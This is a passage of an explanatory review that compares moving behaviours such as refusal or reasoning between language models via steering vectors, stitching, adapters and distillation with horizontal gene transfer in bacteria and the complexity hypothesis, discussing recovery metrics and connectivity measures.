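# Which model behaviours are modular enough to transfer between architectures

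## What it means to move a behaviour between models

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of a text. During training, it acquires many behaviours, which may include refusing to explain how to build a weapon, answering in French, or working through an algebra problem in steps. Researchers can sometimes transfer one of these behaviours from one model, the donor, to another, the recipient, without repeating the training that produced it.

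The practical reason to move a behaviour between models is to avoid redoing work. When a company replaces or retires a model, its engineers have to retrain or discard the fine-tuned add-ons they built for it, as *Cross-LoRA* (2025) points out. Researchers who study what goes on inside models must similarly rebuild their tools for each new one, which Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) call a "transparency tax" in *Atlas-Alignment*.

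A narrow behaviour, meaning a specific way of responding, may be easier to move between models than a capability, meaning the ability to solve a whole class of tasks. For example, multi-step reasoning is a capability that plausibly depends on much more of the network than the narrow behaviour of refusing a harmful request.

### From tokens to the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer's tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. The length of that vector is the model's width, which is 512 in Pythia-70m, a small open research model, and several thousand in large models.

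The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token's vector separately. No layer replaces the vector. Each component reads it, computes something and adds the result back, so every token has a running vector that all the layers share. Researchers call this the residual stream, a view that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). In the notation of *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), the stream after layer ℓ is a plain sum:

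h(ℓ) = h(0) + everything that the components of layers 1 to ℓ have added

Here h(0) is the token's starting vector. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space. French and English text, for example, shift the stream in different directions. Since the stream is a sum, a researcher can add more of the "French" direction, and the later layers will process it along with everything else. This is why a behaviour can look transferable to another model.

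### Why copying fails

Suppose two models of width 2 were trained separately. The donor represents French along (1, 0), while the recipient represents French along (0, 1) and the past tense along (1, 0). Copying the donor's French vector into the recipient makes the recipient write in the past tense.

The design of a transformer does little to prevent such mismatches. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) explains that every component reads from and writes to the stream through a matrix, so one can transform the whole stream, adjust all the matrices to match, and get an identical function with completely different coordinates. *Measured or Real?* (2026) gives the algebra for the last layer of an image classifier. If h is the layer's input vector, W the output weights and Q any rotation, then (WQᵀ)(Qh) = Wh, because QᵀQ is the identity.

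Elhage and colleagues also tried this on a model with 200 million parameters, whose normalization step they had modified to ignore rotations. They multiplied every matrix touching the stream by a random rotation or its inverse. The model's prediction error barely changed, and by much less than it varies between training runs. However, training does favour some coordinates. In a typical layer of their original model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 dimensions had outsized values, which they tentatively attribute to the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights. This makes the axes less arbitrary than the theory implies, but it gives no reason to expect two training runs to put French in the same place.

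Training the same model design from different random starting points can produce very different activations. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine versions of Pythia-70m that differ only in their random starting point. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder, a kind of learned dictionary that breaks activations into features, on one run and applied it to the others. From the third layer on, its reconstructions were worse than guessing the average activation. After he rotated the other run's activations to fit, using one batch of text, the autoencoder explained 85 to 99% of the variance. The rotations looked like random draws from all possible rotations. Individual features still matched imperfectly, with the correlation between when a feature fired in one run and in another averaging only 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer, and these are very small models.

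Models trained on different data share this common structure too. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, used models each trained on a separate corpus in a single language. They took a sentence's vector in one model and looked for its translation among the vectors of another. They found the right sentence 0.2% of the time using the raw coordinates, and 88.7% of the time after applying a single rotation fitted on other translated sentences.

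A rotation is only enough when the two models have the same width. Often they have different architectures, which means they may differ in width, number of layers, attention layout or tokenizer. A vector from a narrow model has too few numbers for a wide one. If the models have different numbers of layers, someone has to decide which donor layer corresponds to which recipient layer. If the tokenizers split the same sentence in different places, there are no matching tokens on which to fit a map. Puri and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing whole passages, keeping the strongest activation of each feature.

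### Four routes

Researchers have four main ways of making the move.

- Stitching activations. A stitch is a learned map from one model's activations to another's, usually affine (a matrix multiplication plus a constant). Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fit theirs on ordinary text, so that a computation can begin in one model and finish in the other.
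- Moving a steering vector. This is a direction that one adds to the residual stream to make a behaviour more or less likely, often computed as the average activation on examples of the behaviour minus the average on counterexamples. Between separately trained models it normally has to pass through a stitch or some similar translation.
- Moving a LoRA adapter. The adapter stores a fine-tuning update as the product of two thin matrices, which one adds to the model's weights. Those matrices work in the coordinates of the model they were made for, so they need translating too, or else the old adapter can serve as a teacher for a new one.
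- Training on the donor's outputs, also known as distillation. The donor produces text or next-token probabilities and the recipient trains on them. Nobody has to translate any coordinates, because the recipient's own training finds a place for the behaviour, but somebody has to pay for that training.

### How far apart the two models are

Papers describe very different experiments as "cross-model" transfer, and at least three distances hide behind the word.

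The shortest move is between models derived from the same base model, such as a base model and the version its developer tuned to follow instructions. These models inherit the same coordinates, and a component can often transfer unchanged. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested two such variants of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 on ordinary text written under the influence of a trait. In one case, a variant's own steering direction improved prediction of the text by 61.3%, compared with 57.3% when the two variants were paired. The same analysis found no consistent improvement between unrelated models.

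The next kind of move is between models of different sizes in the same family. A family is a set of models from one developer that share a design and much of their training data, such as Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Their coordinates and widths differ, but they usually share a tokenizer.

The models differ most when a behaviour moves between families or architectures, for example from Llama to Qwen, where the developer, the data, the tokenizer and the layer layout can all change at once.

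Many "cross-model" results concern only another size in the same family. Chen and colleagues stitched pairs within the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families and left other pairings to future work. *VERS* (2026) carried a steering direction from a model with 1.7 billion parameters to models of up to 235 billion, but all of them are Qwen3 models with one tokenizer. *The Master Key Hypothesis*, a 2026 paper on "cross-model capability transfer", reports its test between families in an appendix, where transfer did about as well as it did within one family. The label "same family" can also overstate the distance between models. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, use it for groups like Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned and mathematical variants, which have the same width and depth and so are cases of the shortest distance.

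A method that works within a single model may not work between model families. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) gave a recipient model access to a donor model's internal state. One version of the method reached the ceiling when donor and recipient were the same model, but scores fell to the floor between families.

The three distances are fairly coarse. McCann's nine Pythia runs, for instance, differ only in their random start but have unrelated coordinates, so they fit none of the three well. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) takes a more careful approach, varying the starting weights, data order, corpus, size and architecture separately.

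### Measuring how much arrived

A raw score after a transfer says little, because the recipient may have shown the behaviour already, or may be hard to change by any means. A better measure is recovery, the gain from the transferred component divided by the gain from one made for the recipient itself:

R = (transferred − base) / (native − base)

Suppose a model refuses 10% of harmful requests. With a steering vector computed from its own activations it refuses 90%, and with a vector from a donor it refuses 70%. Then R = (70 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.75, so the donor's vector produced three quarters of the gain from the model's own vector. An R of 0 means the transfer produced no gain, and a negative R means it made things worse. Sinii and colleagues report R for steering vectors that improve mathematical reasoning, and even among close variants it ranges from 0.94 to −0.34.

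Subtracting the base prevents a transfer that did nothing from getting a high score. Chen and colleagues divide the transferred score directly by the native score, which does little harm if the unsteered model almost never shows the behaviour. But if the base is 50%, the native score 60% and the transferred score 50%, their ratio is 0.83 even though the transfer had no effect, whereas R is 0.

R is unreliable when its denominator, the native component's gain over the base, is small. Suppose the base scores 50% and the native component raises that to only 52%. With 200 test questions, chance alone moves each score by about 3.5 points in either direction, so R could take almost any value. Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, had this problem with a formula of the same form and switched to a ranking measure for their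 main results. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) follows a stricter rule and reports a ratio only when the confidence interval of its denominator excludes zero.

The choice of baseline can also change the denominator. In experiments by Sinii and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 25.8% on six mathematics benchmarks with its own steering vectors. That is 14.1 points more than the plain model scores when it samples each word from its predicted probabilities, but only 4.3 points more than it scores when it always picks the most likely word.

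A good steering vector can take a narrow behaviour such as refusal from rare to nearly universal, which gives R a large and stable denominator. Gains in a capability such as reasoning are often a few points, so a capability might show a low or erratic R simply because the native component had so little effect.

### What else a test has to rule out

Recovery measures only the behaviour of interest. A model that refuses every request scores 100% on refusing harmful ones, and so does a model too damaged to answer anything, if the grader counts gibberish as refusal. A transfer test therefore needs to check other abilities too. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares the steered model with the same model unsteered on predicting Wikipedia text and on 300 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The damage depends a good deal on the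 steering method. Of the methods that *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared, the gentlest stayed within about three MMLU points of the original model, and another lost conversational quality when its target was honesty.

A test also needs a comparison with a random component of equal size, because any intervention on the residual stream will have some effect. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) steered a model with language-specific vectors on a set of mathematics problems. The correct language's vector gave an average score of 65.87. Random vectors of the same length, tuned by the same procedure, gave 62.43, so only about 3.4 points were specific to the language. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) also found modest gains from random directions on a few tasks, including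 JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful requests.

When a transfer is supposed to carry specific content, sending the wrong content is a harder test than sending noise. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* reports one setup with an accuracy of 0.677. It still scored 0.300, against a floor of 0.19, when given the internal state for a different question, so much of the apparent transfer was the receiving side producing answers regardless of what it received. Another setup scored 0.454 but fell to 0.069 under the same test, which makes its result more believable as evidence of transfer.

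Zhou and colleagues made most of these comparisons in one experiment. They ran an English model on a sentence about one country's capital, inserted its activations into a German model that was processing a sentence about another country, and measured how often the English model's answer became more likely. It did in 85% of cases when they rotated the activations first, compared with 98% for the German model's own activations and about 50%, or chance, for random vectors with matching statistics. Across the five languages they tried, unrotated activations did worse than chance. With the random vectors as the baseline, R is roughly 0.73. The success criterion was lenient, since the answer only had to gain probability and not become the most likely one, but the results from the other conditions make it hard to attribute the effect merely to disturbing the German model.

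These tools allow a fair comparison between a narrow behaviour and a capability, using the same method over the same distance. One reason to expect a difference is the complexity hypothesis in evolutionary biology, according to which genes whose products interact with many others move between species less often. But a gap in recovery could also arise because the native gains differ in size, or because the recipient could already perform the narrow behaviour and needed only a small change to show it. The comparison therefore has to establish whether narrow behaviours transfer better than capabilities and, if they do, whether their narrowness is the reason.

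## Gene transfer in bacteria and the number of interactions

Bacteria inherit most of their genes from their parent cell, but they also acquire genes from other bacteria, sometimes from a very distant species, through horizontal gene transfer. *Inference and Evolutionary Impact of Horizontal Gene Transfer in Bacteria* (Mishra, 2025) describes three main mechanisms. A cell can take up loose DNA (transformation), a virus can carry DNA from one cell to another (transduction), or one cell can pass DNA directly to another (conjugation). *Empirical Evidence That Complexity Limits Horizontal Gene Transfer* (Burch, Romanchuk and colleagues, 2023) reports that horizontal transfer has contributed 10 to 20% of the protein-coding genes in most bacterial genomes.

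Some genes move between species far more often than others. A gene's transferability is its tendency to move into a new host and stay there. According to the complexity hypothesis, much of the variation in transferability is due to how many other components a gene's product has to work with.

### Proteins and their partners

Most genes are instructions for building a protein, and many proteins work only while attached to others. The ribosome, the structure that builds all of a cell's proteins, consists of about fifty proteins and a few RNA molecules packed tightly together. A ribosomal protein from another species may have a slightly different surface and fail to fit against the molecules around it. An enzyme that floats freely and breaks down a sugar doesn't need to fit against other proteins.

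Biologists record these relationships as protein-protein interactions. A gene's connectivity is the number of other proteins that its protein interacts with. In one map of the bacterium *E. coli*, the most connected gene has 175 partners, while 785 genes have only one, as Hao, Dewar and colleagues (2022) note in *Gene transferability and sociality do not correlate with gene connectivity*.

The counts also depend on how researchers make them, so numbers of partners can be compared within a study but not between studies. Several of the studies below use STRING, a database that gives each pair of proteins a confidence score of up to 1,000, but each team picks its own cut-off. Burch and colleagues counted pairs scoring above 500 on experimental evidence alone. Hao and colleagues used a cut-off of 400 on a combined score, which also includes indirect evidence such as how often two proteins are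 mentioned together in papers.

### The original hypothesis

Jain, Rivera and Lake (1999) proposed the complexity hypothesis in *Horizontal gene transfer among genomes*. They analysed six complete genomes and 312 sets of orthologs, which are genes in different species that descend from one ancestral gene. They divided the genes into informational and operational genes. Informational genes are involved in copying DNA, transcribing it into RNA and translating the RNA into protein. Operational genes do the cell's routine chemical work, such as making amino acids.

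Operational genes had moved between species more often than informational genes. Jain and colleagues suggested that this was because informational proteins usually belong to large, intricate complexes, so a transferred protein is unlikely to find compatible partners in its new host. *Evolution of the connectivity and indispensability of a transferable gene* (2022) describes a later, broader version of this idea that covers every kind of interaction between a gene or its product and the host, not only those that hold a complex together.

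Some well-known transfers fit the idea. The review *Incompatibility and Interchangeability in Molecular Evolution* (2022) gives the example of the enzymes that build peptidoglycan, the mesh in bacterial cell walls. These have moved extensively into bacteria and organelles that live inside other cells. The enzymes of glycolysis, the pathway that breaks down glucose, came to complex cells from bacteria living inside them and replaced the existing machinery. In both pathways the enzymes act one after another and do not join into a large complex. Each enzyme depends on the others to supply its molecules, but it only has to accept the right molecule, whatever its source. A gene can therefore belong to a long and important process and still have few of the interactions that matter here.

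The original paper inferred the importance of connectivity from what informational genes do, and only later papers measured connectivity. *Complexity, connectivity, and duplicability as barriers to lateral gene transfer* (Wellner, Lurie and Gophna, 2007) found that transferred genes take part in fewer protein-protein interactions, and that essential genes with high connectivity, which rarely exist in duplicate, pass mostly from parent to offspring. *The impact of horizontal gene transfer in shaping operons* (Davids and Zhang, 2008) found more interactions among core genes than among transferred ones in *E. coli*.

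Neither result settles whether connectivity is the cause. Davids and Zhang also found that cells use core genes more heavily, and that strain-specific genes outside their transferred group had low connectivity too. Connectivity is one of many differences between informational and operational genes, and any of them could make informational genes less likely to transfer.

### Function or connectivity

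Cohen, Gophna and Pupko (2011), in *The complexity hypothesis revisited*, tried to separate the effect of a gene's function on transfer from the effect of how many interaction partners it has. They used records of which species have each gene family. If a species has a family that all its close relatives lack, a transfer is a likely explanation. A statistical model of gains and losses along the evolutionary tree can estimate how many such transfers occurred.

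Families with more partners tended to transfer less often. Connectivity still had a statistically significant effect on transfer among genes with similar functions, but function had no significant effect among genes with similar connectivity. So informational genes seem to transfer rarely largely because they have many partners. Function could still have some direct effect, since a real difference can fall short of significance.

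This analysis depends on inferring transfers that nobody observed. Hao and colleagues object that patterns of presence and absence lump together genes that a species gained or lost in different ways, including duplication and deletion. A benchmark that Mishra ran with the biologist Martin Lercher is somewhat reassuring. Genes that arrive on one piece of DNA should start out as neighbours in the new genome, so a good method should often infer that neighbouring genes arrived together. By this standard, methods based on presence and absence did better than methods that compare each gene's family tree with the tree of the species. The result supports the general approach, but it doesn't show that every transfer inferred this way happened.

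Existing genomes are also limited evidence because they contain only the transfers that lasted. Biologists usually recognise a transfer because the gene's sequence looks out of place, so a gene from a near-identical relative leaves hardly any trace. This makes it difficult to tell whether a highly connected gene fails because it is foreign or because it is an extra copy.

### The balance hypothesis

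An additional gene copy can do harm even if it is a perfect match. Suppose a complex needs proteins A and B in equal numbers. If a cell acquires a second copy of the gene for A, it may make too much A, and the surplus can form incomplete complexes or bind to the wrong molecules. Papp, Pál and Hurst proposed this balance hypothesis in 2003, based on work in yeast. Proteins with many partners are more likely to need a strict ratio, so the hypothesis also predicts that highly connected genes will transfer less.

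The two hypotheses differ over the effect of divergence, which is measured as the percentage of amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) that differ between the donor's and the recipient's versions of the protein a gene encodes. Under the balance hypothesis, divergence makes no difference, because an excess of the protein is harmful even if it is identical to the recipient's own. An identical protein fits all its partners perfectly under the complexity hypothesis, and the harm increases with divergence.

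A toy model shows why the number of partners should then matter more at greater distances. Suppose that each interaction fails with probability p, independently of the others, and that the transfer succeeds only if all k interactions work. The chance of success is

(1 − p)^k

Let p be 0.2% for a closely related donor and 2% for a distant one. The table compares this with the balance hypothesis, for which the numbers are made up to show the pattern.

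| | Close donor | Distant donor | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity, 5 partners | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Complexity, 50 partners | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Balance, 5 partners | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Balance, 50 partners | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

In both cases the gene with 50 partners does worse on average, so finding that connected genes transfer less is not enough to decide between the hypotheses. Their predictions differ in the last column. Under the complexity hypothesis, the drop from moving to a distant donor is six times as large for the highly connected gene as for the other one.

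Statisticians call this an interaction between connectivity and divergence (which has nothing to do with the interactions between proteins). One can write transferability T as

T = a + b·k + c·d + e·k·d

where k is connectivity, d is divergence and the other letters are constants to estimate from data. The balance hypothesis predicts that b is negative and e is zero. The complexity hypothesis predicts that e is negative.

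### Seventy-four genomes in *E. coli*

Burch and colleagues found a way to test this with existing data. To sequence the first bacterial genomes, laboratories broke each genome into random fragments, inserted the fragments into plasmids (small DNA molecules that replicate separately from the chromosome), put the plasmids into *E. coli* and sequenced whatever grew. The laboratories had unintentionally tried to transfer nearly every gene of every species they sequenced into the same recipient. If a gene harmed *E. coli*, cells carrying it grew poorly or died, and the gene appeared less often in the resulting collection of sequences, or library.

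An earlier team had used these libraries to look for genes that never appeared. Its follow-up experiments showed that *E. coli* made proteins from most of the foreign genes, and that this protein production was critical to whether a gene went missing. Burch and colleagues instead counted how often each gene appeared, in libraries from 70 bacteria and 4 archaea. Archaea are single-celled organisms that resemble bacteria but form a separate and very old branch of life.

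The team corrected the raw counts for gene length and position. A long gene is less likely to fit entirely inside a random fragment, and gene length alone explained up to 43% of the variation within a library. Position matters because a dividing bacterium starts copying its chromosome at a fixed point, so it holds more copies of the genes near that point. The team divided each gene's count by the value expected from its length, and then by the value expected from its position. The result, relative coverage, is about 1 for a gene that appears as often as expected and lower for one that *E. coli* tolerates badly.

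For each *E. coli* gene, they then collected the orthologs from the other species and calculated the average relative coverage, which measures transferability, and the slope of relative coverage against divergence, which measures how much transferability falls as the donor's version diverges from the *E. coli* gene. A slope based on five orthologs is mostly noise, so they kept only the 1,295 genes with at least 16 orthologs and a wide enough spread of divergence.

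As the complexity hypothesis predicted, genes with more partners had lower average coverage, and their coverage fell more steeply with divergence. The corresponding prediction for language models would be that a behaviour's dependence on the rest of the network matters more when the donor and recipient are further apart.

Connectivity is correlated with other properties of a gene, including its function and how heavily *E. coli* uses its own version. Burch and colleagues removed the part of each result that these two properties could predict and tested what remained. Connectivity still had a clear effect on average coverage (P = 2 × 10⁻⁷), as did its interaction with divergence (P = 0.0027). They also tested the 192 genes involved in translation and the 1,102 others separately. The effects were negative and similar in size in both groups, although the interaction was only just significant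 outside translation (P = 0.046). This agreement is their best evidence that the number of interaction partners, rather than informational function itself, limits gene transfer.

The effects are small, however. With function and usage controlled, 100 additional partners lower a gene's relative coverage by about 0.065. They also steepen the slope by 0.0033 per percentage point of divergence, which adds a further loss of about 0.1 if two versions differ by 30 points more.

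Connectivity explained 16% of the variance in average coverage before the controls (R² = 0.16) and 2% after them (R² = 0.02). For the interaction, the published test statistic implies a share below 1%. Burch and colleagues regard the controlled figures as underestimates. Function and connectivity are correlated, so controlling for function also removes some of the effect of connectivity. Many proteins also have undiscovered partners, which weakens any correlation with the true number. Consistent with this, connectivity explained 9% of the controlled variance among translation genes, whose partners are well known, and 1% among the rest. Their most generous analysis, which covered only translation genes and did not control for usage, reached 31%.

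The leftover variation is hard to explain. Among genes with more than 80 partners, the team compared the ten that transferred best with the ten that transferred worst. Both lists consisted of ribosomal proteins and parts of RNA polymerase, the enzyme complex that transcribes DNA, and the team could see no difference in kind between them. Ribosomal protein S4 transferred well, for example, while S7 transferred badly. Perhaps a few contacts with strict requirements matter more than the total number, in which case a count of partners is a crude measure of how embedded a protein is.

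(Readers who look up the paper may be confused by its "Significance" box, which states the basic pattern backwards, with informational genes transferring more often than operational ones. The discussion has it the right way round.)

A comparison of natural transfers supports the role of evolutionary distance. Kanhere and Vingron (2009), in *Horizontal Gene Transfers in prokaryotes show differential preferences*, found that translation genes had moved between bacteria more often than metabolic genes, which contradicts the simple rule that informational genes do not move. Translation genes rarely moved between archaea and bacteria, however. Kanhere and Vingron explain this by the complexity hypothesis. A ribosomal protein from another bacterium fits the recipient's machinery reasonably well, while one from an archaeon probably does not.

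### Evidence against a general rule

Acar Kirit and colleagues (2020) ran a more controlled experiment and found that a protein's number of interaction partners had no significant effect. They transferred 44 genes from a single donor genome and measured how much each harmed the recipient, more precisely than sequencing libraries allow. Longer proteins and proteins with more disordered regions, meaning stretches without a fixed shape, were more harmful.

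Burch and colleagues reply that 44 genes are too few. Their objection is convincing if the true effect is as weak as their own controlled estimate. With 44 genes, a standard test has only about a 15% chance of detecting a relationship with an R² of 0.02. If R² were 0.16, the chance would be about 77%, and the null result would be stronger evidence. The better measurements of Acar Kirit and colleagues should also have made any real relationship easier to detect. Their experiment therefore gives some evidence against a strong effect of connectivity, but very little against a weak one. It could not test the interaction with divergence, because every gene came from the same donor.

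Hao and colleagues compared genes on chromosomes with genes on plasmids in 134 species. Plasmids are one of the main vehicles of horizontal transfer, so the complexity hypothesis predicts that their genes will have few interaction partners. As predicted, chromosomal genes had about 2.6 times as many partners as plasmid genes on average, and they had more in 132 of the 134 species.

But plasmids differ in how easily they move. Conjugative plasmids carry all the genes needed to move between cells. Mobilizable plasmids depend on a conjugative plasmid in the same cell for some of the transfer machinery, and non-mobilizable plasmids cannot transfer this way. If frequent transfer keeps connectivity low, genes on conjugative plasmids should have the fewest partners and genes on non-mobilizable plasmids the most. Compared with chromosomal genes, those on conjugative plasmids had 17.0 fewer partners,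 those on mobilizable plasmids 16.9 fewer and those on non-mobilizable plasmids 14.2 fewer. Hao and colleagues concluded that mobility has no real influence, partly because a simpler model that pools all plasmids fitted the data better. They also found no clear pattern when they sorted plasmids by the range of hosts that carry them.

In their figures, mobilizable and non-mobilizable plasmids differ by 2.75 partners in the predicted direction, a gap that was statistically significant on its own. But it is small next to the gap of at least 14 between any kind of plasmid and the chromosome. Whatever separates plasmid genes from chromosomal ones affects plasmids that rarely transfer almost as strongly as it affects mobile ones.

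Hao and colleagues suspect that highly connected genes are scarce on plasmids because plasmids are easily lost. A dividing cell sometimes fails to pass a plasmid on to both daughters, and a plasmid that burdens its host tends to disappear. A gene that the cell cannot live without is therefore safer on the chromosome, and essential genes tend to have many interaction partners. They cite an experiment in which putting an essential *E. coli* gene on a plasmid made the plasmid more likely to be lost. If they are right, whether highly connected genes would work in another species has little to do with their scarcity on plasmids.

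The way they counted partners may also exaggerate the contrast. The combined STRING score relies partly on whether two genes occur in the same species or sit near each other in many genomes. A gene that often moves between genomes will not consistently appear with the same genes, so it could score as poorly connected for that reason alone. The score's use of text-mining could add to the problem if biologists have studied plasmid genes less. Burch and colleagues largely avoided this by using only experimental evidence.

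The causation could also run in the opposite direction, with frequent transfer producing low connectivity. A gene that survives by moving from host to host will do better if it works in many different hosts, and over time selection may remove its dependence on any particular partner. Biologists call this the simplicity hypothesis. A correlation across existing genomes would look the same either way. The libraries that Burch and colleagues analysed are less open to this objection because the laboratories made the transfers themselves and *E. coli* had no time to adapt to them, although the genes still had their own evolutionary histories.

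### Arriving and staying

A transferred gene must enter a new host and then persist in its descendants, and connectivity might affect one stage more than the other. In *The Fate of Horizontally Acquired Genes*, Mishra, Weit and Lercher (2026) studied both stages in 33,918 bacterial genomes. They searched for genes that are almost identical in two phyla, the broadest divisions of bacteria. Phyla separated so long ago that a gene inherited from their common ancestor should have changed substantially, so a near-identical pair suggests a transfer after the split. They counted pairs with identical proteins as recent transfers, and pairs at least 91.75% identical as older ones.

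Identical pairs were very common, and slightly different ones were much rarer. From there down to the cut-off, each level of similarity had roughly the same number of pairs. The authors infer that bacteria lose most such genes before the genes accumulate even a few mutations, and tend to keep the rest for a long time.

Transferred genes had 6.81 partners on average, against 38.37 for genes in pairs that showed no sign of transfer. The complexity hypothesis predicts a difference in this direction, but the averages probably overstate its size for typical genes because they are taken over pairs of genes. A family present in 1,000 genomes contributes far more pairs than one present in ten, and the most widespread families tend to be essential and well connected. The authors also ranked families by number of transfers and by connectivity. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which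 ranges from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical), was weak and not significant (−0.14 for recent transfers and −0.11 for older ones).

Older transfers had more partners on average than recent ones (6.95 against 5.99), which fits the hypothesis less well. If foreign genes fail because they have too many partners, bacteria should lose the most connected ones early, and the survivors should have fewer partners than the new arrivals. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the kinds of genes that persist reflect usefulness to the host more than the complexity of the genes.

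A difference of one partner is a small basis for that conclusion. The P-value was 0.033, from a test that shuffled gene pairs between the recent and older groups. The authors acknowledge that a single transfer can produce several pairs when closely related genomes all contain the same gene. Such pairs are not independent evidence, so the uncertainty is probably larger than the P-value indicates.

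Even if the difference is real, the complexity hypothesis could still be true. Genes with dozens of partners may do so much harm that their hosts die out before anyone samples them, so these genes would not appear even among the recent transfers. Nearly all the genes in that group would then have few partners, and whether they stay would depend on how useful they are. The recent group may also include many mobile elements, stretches of DNA that copy or move themselves around genomes. They need few host proteins, and hosts often gain and lose them quickly.

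The functions of the transferred genes could help to decide between these readings, but the paper's accounts of them conflict. The results section reports that genes for metabolism are scarcer among transfers than among other genes, that genes for translation, transcription and DNA repair are more common, and that these biases are stronger among older transfers. It then describes this pattern as consistent with the complexity hypothesis, which predicts the reverse. The abstract and discussion describe older transfers as rich in metabolic genes, and the discussion adds that they are poor in informational ones. One of the two accounts must have the direction wrong, and until the authors clarify which, the functional results support neither reading.

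*Co-occurrence is associated with horizontal gene transfer across marine bacteria* (2025), another large comparison, also found a difference between fresh and established transfers, which it grouped by how similar the sequences still are. Among transfers with 95 to 99% identity, the kinds of genes that earlier research had found to be rarely transferred were rare. At 99% or more, the results were mixed, and several of those kinds were unexpectedly common. This fits the idea that many sorts of genes arrive and selection later removes the unsuitable ones. However, one of the kinds expected to be rare was lipid metabolism, which is an operational function. The pattern is evidently messier than a division between informational and operational genes, and the study sorted genes by function, not connectivity.

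### Adding a gene or replacing one

All these averages mix transfers that place quite different demands on the transferred gene. A transfer can add a gene that the recipient lacked or replace the recipient's own version. Kloub, Gosselin and colleagues (2024) examine the two kinds separately in *Investigating Additive and Replacing Horizontal Gene Transfers Using Phylogenies and Whole Genomes*, using the bacterial genus *Aeromonas* as their case.

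The number of partners should matter most when a foreign gene replaces the recipient's own. If the recipient's ribosomal protein is gone, the foreign one has to take over every contact. In the *E. coli* libraries, the recipient still had its own version, so the foreign protein only had to avoid interfering with it. A foreign protein could interfere by, for instance, binding to the right partners and then working badly. Those libraries might therefore understate how hard it is to replace a highly connected gene.

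A gene that is new to the recipient faces neither problem. A gene for breaking down an antibiotic, for example, may have no counterpart in the recipient whose partners it could disrupt, and it may need little from the host beyond the ordinary machinery for making proteins. Burch and colleagues left such genes out because their measure of divergence requires an *E. coli* version to compare with. They say that the effect of complexity on these genes is still an open question, even though antibiotic resistance is among the best-known examples of horizontal transfer. Surveys of natural transfers, however, can include new genes along with replacements. If many of the genes that move are additions with few partners, a gap like the one between 6.81 and 38.37 partners could arise even if foreign versions of highly connected genes worked well.

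## Connectivity and divergence in language models

The complexity hypothesis concerns proteins, so testing it on language models requires counterparts for its three quantities: transferability, connectivity and divergence. Recovery can stand in for transferability, but the other two have no standard definition. A behaviour's connectivity should be the number of other parts of the model it must interact with to work. Divergence should be how much the donor and recipient differ in those parts. Several existing measures come close to one or the other, though most were built for other purposes.

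### Measuring connectivity

The number of directions in the residual stream needed to control a behaviour is the easiest thing to count. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) defines steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that bring out the behaviour when added and suppress it when removed. Further directions improve neither result much. By this measure, refusal of harmful requests has a dimensionality of one, while five directions were too few for refusal in a model prompted to refuse everything.

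How many behaviours appear modular depends on how one searches. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) studied how models keep facts about an alternative scene, such as the one inside a painting, separate from facts about the world around it. In a Qwen model, one learned direction switched the answer to the other scene's value 88% of the time, and two did so 97% of the time. Directions built by hand did no better than a random one, at 58%, so someone who tried only those would have missed that the behaviour has a simple control.

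A deeper problem is that the number of directions that control a behaviour doesn't measure how much of the network produces it. A single direction could trigger a process that involves most of the network.

Researchers can look for the parts of a model that produce a behaviour by disabling attention heads, layers or neurons and seeing which ones matter. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, did this for six tasks in five models and found that the results depended on the size of the parts. When they disabled attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, mostly the same parts mattered from one example of a task to the next. But disabling another task's parts did almost as much damage as disabling the task's own, with a difference of 0.7 percentage points under their main method, so unrelated tasks look alike at this level. With single neurons the difference was 29.4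 points, but a typical example shared only 3.9% of its important neurons with the task's common set, so the list of important neurons changes with nearly every prompt.

Another drawback of heads is that one head can have different effects in different tasks. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) describes a head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes words about cities when the task is to name a capital, and words about companies when the task is to name a product's maker. Two behaviours that use this head don't necessarily depend on each other.

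Counts of this kind also measure a behaviour's size, not how many connections it has. Ribosomal protein S7, for example, is a single compact molecule with many partners. A capability could likewise occupy very few neurons and still need precise inputs from throughout the rest of the network.

The third approach is to change a behaviour and count what else changes. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered about fifty behaviours in each of three models and had another model score the output on 67 behaviours. Steering a behaviour had between 22 and 33 significant side effects on average. In Gemma-3-4B, steering the model to show more initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering its detection of harmful intent changed only 9.

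Many of the side effects in these counts are the same effect, so the counts are less like a protein's number of partners than they appear. A single pattern, running roughly from terse answers to elaborate ones, accounted for about 64% of the variance in the table of effects. A behaviour that makes answers longer will therefore seem to have dozens of connections.

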